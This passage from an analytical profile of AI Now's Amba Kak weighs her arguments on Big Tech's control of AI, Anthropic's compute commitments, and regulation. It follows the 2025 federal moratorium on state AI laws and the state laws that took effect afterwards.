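Kak was still making the argument in October 2026. The AI Now Institute's summary of her interview with Agents of Tech, *The $5 Trillion AI Bet You're Already Paying For*, refers to a "slow bailout" at public expense and to consolidation among tech monopolies.

### Open-weight models

In 2023, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker doubted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers, would reduce the largest tech companies' power. Many of the projects used computing credits from those companies or shared revenue with them, and Big Tech had long profited from open-source software that others had written. They also objected that the term "open-source AI" covered everything from Meta's LLaMA-2, which they considered comparatively closed, to the fully open Pythia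 models from the research group EleutherAI.

They didn't foresee how much of the competition would come from China. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. The claim that anyone building a large model must work with Microsoft, Google or Amazon is untrue of these Chinese developers. An American start-up can now build its product on a free Chinese model without relying on OpenAI.

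A company that uses an open-weight model still has to run it somewhere, and will often rent the computers from one of the same three clouds. Free models push down what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, while a cloud company gets paid whichever model its customer runs. China also has its own giants, including Alibaba, which is both a large cloud provider and a model developer. So open weights have substantially weakened the claim that a few American companies control the models, but have done much less to weaken the claim that they control computing power.

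### Anthropic's commitments and the rise of new giants

The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is a harder test of Kak's argument, because she describes them as dependent on older companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to its pre-IPO filings. Glickman and colleagues had written that April that AI companies were struggling to build a business with corporate customers, but this was out of date within months for Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. The company also made an operating profit in the second quarter, so AI Now's 2025 claim that profitable AI was not "even on the horizon" was wrong for at least one developer and one quarter.

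Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. Despite its enormous sales, its profits depend on what its suppliers charge, which is close to what Kak would predict.

Anthropic's long-term commitments are far larger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. A later amendment raised the total slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, a little more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its revenue was still growing quickly, but with bills this large it can't afford a long slump in demand.

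Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts them at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, together just under a third of all Anthropic's commitments. As Kak's account would lead one to expect, three large, established companies are guaranteed a large income from a company that competes with their own AI products. But much of the remaining money may go elsewhere. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story published by KSL about an earlier draft of the filing, lists six partners in the construction program. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers.

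Anthropic is a big enough customer to have some power over its suppliers. Google would have a serious problem if Anthropic couldn't pay, and Anthropic can take new business to Amazon or Microsoft if Google's terms are poor. OpenAI couldn't take new business to another supplier in November 2023.

"All roads lead to big tech" is therefore less accurate than it was when Kak and her coauthors described OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. The broader claim that a few companies control AI has held up better. Only a company that is already huge can sign contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars or design its own chips, and a new developer would now need more money to match Anthropic than any start-up needed in 2023. Kak tends to treat control by the old giants and control by any small group as the same problem, but they call for different remedies. If regulators made Google and Amazon sell their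 stakes in Anthropic, for example, the two companies would lose some influence, but Anthropic would be just as large.

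## Her case for regulation and the fight over state AI laws

Kak wants governments to start with the laws they already have. In October 2023 she told a House subcommittee that privacy, consumer protection and competition law could handle much of what worries people about AI. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Kak (2023) argued that starting from scratch would mostly help large companies, because it delays any rules and gives those companies more influence over them. She preferred to split AI into its inputs (data, computing power and labor) and regulate each one. For example, a competition authority could stop a cloud company from using its dominance to hold back rival AI developers, and a privacy regulator could limit the personal data any of them collect. Congress could then look for harms that these laws didn't reach.

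Kak did want Congress to pass one new law immediately, a general federal privacy law, which the US lacks. She asked for one like the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that the same committee had backed in 2022. Congress still hasn't passed one. At a May 2025 hearing, Democrats accused Republican leaders of killing a later privacy bill, and the Republican chairman answered that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, official hearing record, 2026).

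### Data minimization

Kak wanted a law centered on data minimization, which puts reasonable limits on the personal data a company may collect, use and keep. Under a related principle, purpose limitation, a company should use data only for the purpose it was collected for, or a closely related one. If a child asks an Alexa speaker for a song, Amazon needs the recording to find the song, but it doesn't need to keep the recording indefinitely and use it to improve Alexa. The FTC penalized Amazon for doing that, and Kak used the case to show that regulators could already apply the principle.

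These limits apply whether or not anyone clicks "I agree". Kak thought this mattered most at work, where an employee can hardly refuse monitoring software that the boss has installed. She also pointed out that nobody can steal data that a company never collected.

Huddleston (2024), testifying for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that data minimization and deletion rules could disrupt AI. She argued that developers often reduce bias by using larger and more varied data sets, and that a medical model may need sensitive information to be accurate. This is a good argument against a rigid duty to delete. It is weaker against a rule that limits companies to the data they reasonably need, since a hospital training a diagnostic model could explain why it needs varied scans. Such a rule would most affect the companies Kak had in mind, which collect data for one service and later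 use it to train a model.

Kak also expects privacy law to help competition by making it harder for Big Tech to buy up data. But a company that has already trained on a decade of personal data would keep much of its advantage over a newcomer that has to follow the new law.

### The burden of proof and the comparison with banks

Kak also wants to shift the burden of proof to companies, so that they must show a product is safe before selling it. In her 2023 interview with *The Atlantic*, she compared AI companies with large banks. A large bank has to open its books to examiners and hold enough capital to absorb losses, rather than just assure the government that it is sound. Since the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve has also run stress tests on the largest US banks to estimate whether each could survive a severe recession.

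The comparison between AI companies and banks works well for size and secrecy. Outsiders can't see the risks inside either kind of company, and in both industries one failure can hurt people who never chose to deal with the company. Bank supervision is also continuous, which suits AI products because companies keep changing them after release.

Measurement is the main difficulty. A stress test shows how much capital a bank would have left, a number that regulators and banks both understand. Nobody has a comparable number for a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. Even with good numbers, supervision can fail. Federal Reserve staff had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, weeks before Kak's interview, but hadn't made it fix them in time. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators may have no institution left to supervise.

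Banks also don't need approval for every loan they offer, so banking is an imperfect model for the regulation Kak wants. Medicines regulation is closer, and AI's defenders in Congress dislike it for that reason. At the 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, worried that developers would have to send an algorithm to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration and wait while China kept releasing models. Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst described European start-ups that sent auditors material on three models and heard nothing useful for over a year. He also complained that Europe requires data sets to be "free of errors", but the final AI Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

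Kak asked the committee for bans on the worst uses, disclosure by developers and the businesses that use their models, and impact assessments to check whether a system works as its seller says. These rules would shift some of the burden of proof, but she didn't ask for advance approval, so most products could still go on sale without permission.

### Whether AI moves too fast for law

Kak told The Good Robot that the idea of technology outrunning the law was among the popular sayings she hates most. She pointed out that EU lawmakers had been working on AI for at least five years, since well before ChatGPT. Myers West cited Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition cameras led staff to throw out innocent shoppers or call the police. The FTC banned the chain from using the technology for five years, under a statute passed in 1914.

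Italy is a better example, and Kak had used it in her 2023 testimony. The country's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT about four months after its release, under a data protection law that predated it. Italy lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information and let them keep their conversations out of its training data.

Her opponents could also cite the EU's five years to support their own case. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT during negotiations. Kak recalled that in late 2023 they nearly dropped those rules for fear of hurting European companies. Bhargava told Congress that models change every three to six months. Broad duties, such as not deceiving customers, work well despite such changes, but a statute that sorts AI systems into technical categories will need regular revision.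 Kak's answer is therefore right about the older laws she wants to enforce but less convincing about the AI Act.

### The moratorium bill and her testimony

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to that year's large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. It passed two House committees in about a week, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *ROUNDUP* (2025), a collection of hostile reactions published by a group that campaigns against Big Tech. States could still have enforced general laws that didn't single out AI, such as those against fraud, and laws meant mainly to help companies deploy AI.

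That month, according to the AI Now Institute's press list, Kak told the *Financial Times* that there was "incredible momentum" in the states, which were filling a gap left by Washington and going after the most "abhorrent" uses. She also questioned, in a comment to CalMatters, whether the exceptions would protect California's privacy law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told critics like her to "read the freaking bill".

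She testified on May 21, a week after the committee had approved the provision. Her first example was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She later returned to the case to argue that some harms have no remedy, so "prevention is the cure". She also mentioned systems that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. These examples are good evidence of harm, but they are an awkward argument for trusting states, because state agencies ran both systems.

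Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that American AI companies were "squeezed" by overzealous regulation from Europe and excessive mandates from the states (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony*). He didn't think consumers needed the new state laws, because consumer protection and civil rights law already covered AI. This was close to Kak's argument from 2023. Kak replied that if general rules were enough, companies wouldn't be releasing so many products that exploit children. Her reply doesn't contradict her earlier testimony, which had asked Congress to strengthen existing law as well as use it, but her opponents could easily use her slogan that the tools already exist.

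### Costs for start-ups and competition with China

Supporters of the moratorium had a serious argument that differing state AI laws would hurt small companies. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, and Thierer noted that even the definition of "artificial intelligence" varied among them. Obernolte argued that Big Tech could cope with this, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Bhargava, who had run a digital-assets start-up, remembered struggling against larger rivals that had lawyers for every state. His firm had also invested in Anthropic, so his interests weren't limited to small companies.

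Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the ban, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. She and Kak objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed anything to replace their laws. Obernolte said he hoped the ban would last months, and that the ten-year term was meant to get everyone to negotiate. He blamed the states for the lack of a federal privacy law, saying that once they have their own laws, they fight to protect them. This reasonably explains why he wanted to act early, but a ten-year ban also removes most of the industry's reason to negotiate.

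Kak's best answer on small business was that many of AI's customers are small businesses. She argued that they need protection from exaggerated sales claims, and information from the developers whose models they use, because a developer may blame them when something goes wrong. Neither side had figures for the cost of state laws. When a Colorado Republican asked for some, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce offered only an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one part of the EU's AI Act.

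The other main argument concerned China. Bhargava put Chinese models at 85 to 90 percent of the level of the best American ones, and the gap has remained small since. But a law against election deepfakes or insurers' use of AI to deny claims seems unlikely to slow the training of a new model. California's SB 1047 might have done so, but Governor Newsom had vetoed it, so the argument applied mostly to laws that states might pass later.

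### How narrow the state laws were

Kak answered the patchwork argument by saying that critics were counting proposed bills, while the laws states had passed were mostly modest. She told the subcommittee that about half of those bills were about deepfakes. The Intercept reported her view that even the most sweeping laws, in California and Colorado, mostly required companies to disclose when they use AI. She said other states had targeted the worst conduct, including AI "revenge porn".

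This is a fair description of California at the time. One of its main AI laws from 2024 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and another requires large providers to help people identify AI-generated content. It is less fair to Colorado. Kak described that state's law as disclosures plus impact assessments, but it also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters, and it let people appeal decisions that went against them. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, warned when he signed it that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and he later supported the federal moratorium. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

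Kak's allies also described the laws differently. *Critical Questions for the House Hearing* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) warned that the moratorium would wipe out hundreds of existing state laws. Even if each law is narrow and reasonable, hundreds of them can be expensive for a small company to follow. Kak was right that the laws weren't a European-style regime, but she never really addressed how many there were.

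### The Senate vote and her turn to public pressure

Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that enforced their AI laws risked losing funds. Kak told PolitiFact that this was "really a strange bargain" for lawmakers of either party whose rural voters needed the money. By July 1 the proposed ban had shrunk to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that day to remove it from the bill (a count also reported in the Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*).

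Kak told Bloomberg that social media had shown it is difficult, "maybe even impossible", to catch up with the industry once its business models are entrenched. A week later she told *MIT Technology Review*, in excerpts that the AI Now Institute reprints, that a larger and more varied coalition had formed for AI regulation, and that anxiety about AI was "creating solidarities that maybe didn't exist before". But she added that it is easy to agree on what people don't want and harder to work out what they do want.

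The caution was justified. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, also voted to remove the ban after a compromise fell apart, so the 99 senators who voted that way did not necessarily all support state AI laws. He soon proposed another bill, which the Tech Oversight Project says would let the White House waive federal rules for AI companies.

Kak had already said in June that her institute needed a different approach. She told *WIRED*, in comments reprinted by the AI Now Institute, that the institute had been "quite focused" on government policy but that this wouldn't succeed "unless power is built from below". She wanted people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives", not as "this abstract tech thing over there". The moratorium fight fits this view, since child safety and broadband money probably moved more senators than theories of AI governance did.

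Kak had expressed similar views before this change. On The Good Robot in January 2024, she said that no single regulation would break up the concentration of power and that the answer would come from a wider political movement. She also called the EU AI Act weak on competition and pointed to the EU's Digital Markets Act instead.

The AI Now Institute's press list includes two pieces from Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, without naming their authors. Its excerpt from the May 23 piece, a collection of expert views on the moratorium, matches Kak's testimony almost word for word, so she very likely wrote or contributed to that passage. According to the June 11 essay, a federal law that requires basic disclosure but blocks stricter state rules could be as harmful as no regulation. Kak had made a similar point about weak regulation on Computer Says Maybe, but that isn't enough to credit her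 with the essay.

### State laws after the moratorium

House leaders later took a similar provision to override state AI laws out of the annual defense bill after objections from both parties, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine*. On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. In Tech Policy Press' *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), law professor Olivier Sylvain expected the order to fail quickly in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but a small state may still drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or keep its funding.

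The FTC became part of the same effort. EPIC's *Truthout* (2026), an excerpt published by a digital rights group, describes a policy the agency proposed in 2026 as an attempt to undermine state regulation of AI. This is a problem for Kak's 2023 remedy of enforcing existing law, because enforcement depends on who runs the agencies. The FTC, which she had advised, was now working against the state laws she was defending.

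States kept legislating anyway, introducing roughly 1,500 AI bills in 2026. California's SB 53 took effect that January, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which is the closest any of these laws comes to Kak's comparison with banks.

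These laws regulate the most powerful models directly, so her 2025 description is out of date. They also weaken the case for the moratorium, because a start-up in a garage is far below New York's revenue threshold and a company the size of OpenAI can manage two reporting deadlines.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had designed addictive products it knew would harm children. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the settlement came eight days into a trial, part of wider litigation against social media companies that began in 2022. Kak, interviewed the day after the settlement for Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), called it "the least they can do". She argued that fines and lawsuits come after the damage, and that AI needs "rules of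 the road" that deal with the business model. State prosecutors had won the money and changes to how Meta's products work for minors without a new law from Congress. But the states had sued almost three years earlier, in October 2023, and Kak had told Congress in 2025 that some of the children harmed by AI couldn't be helped afterwards.
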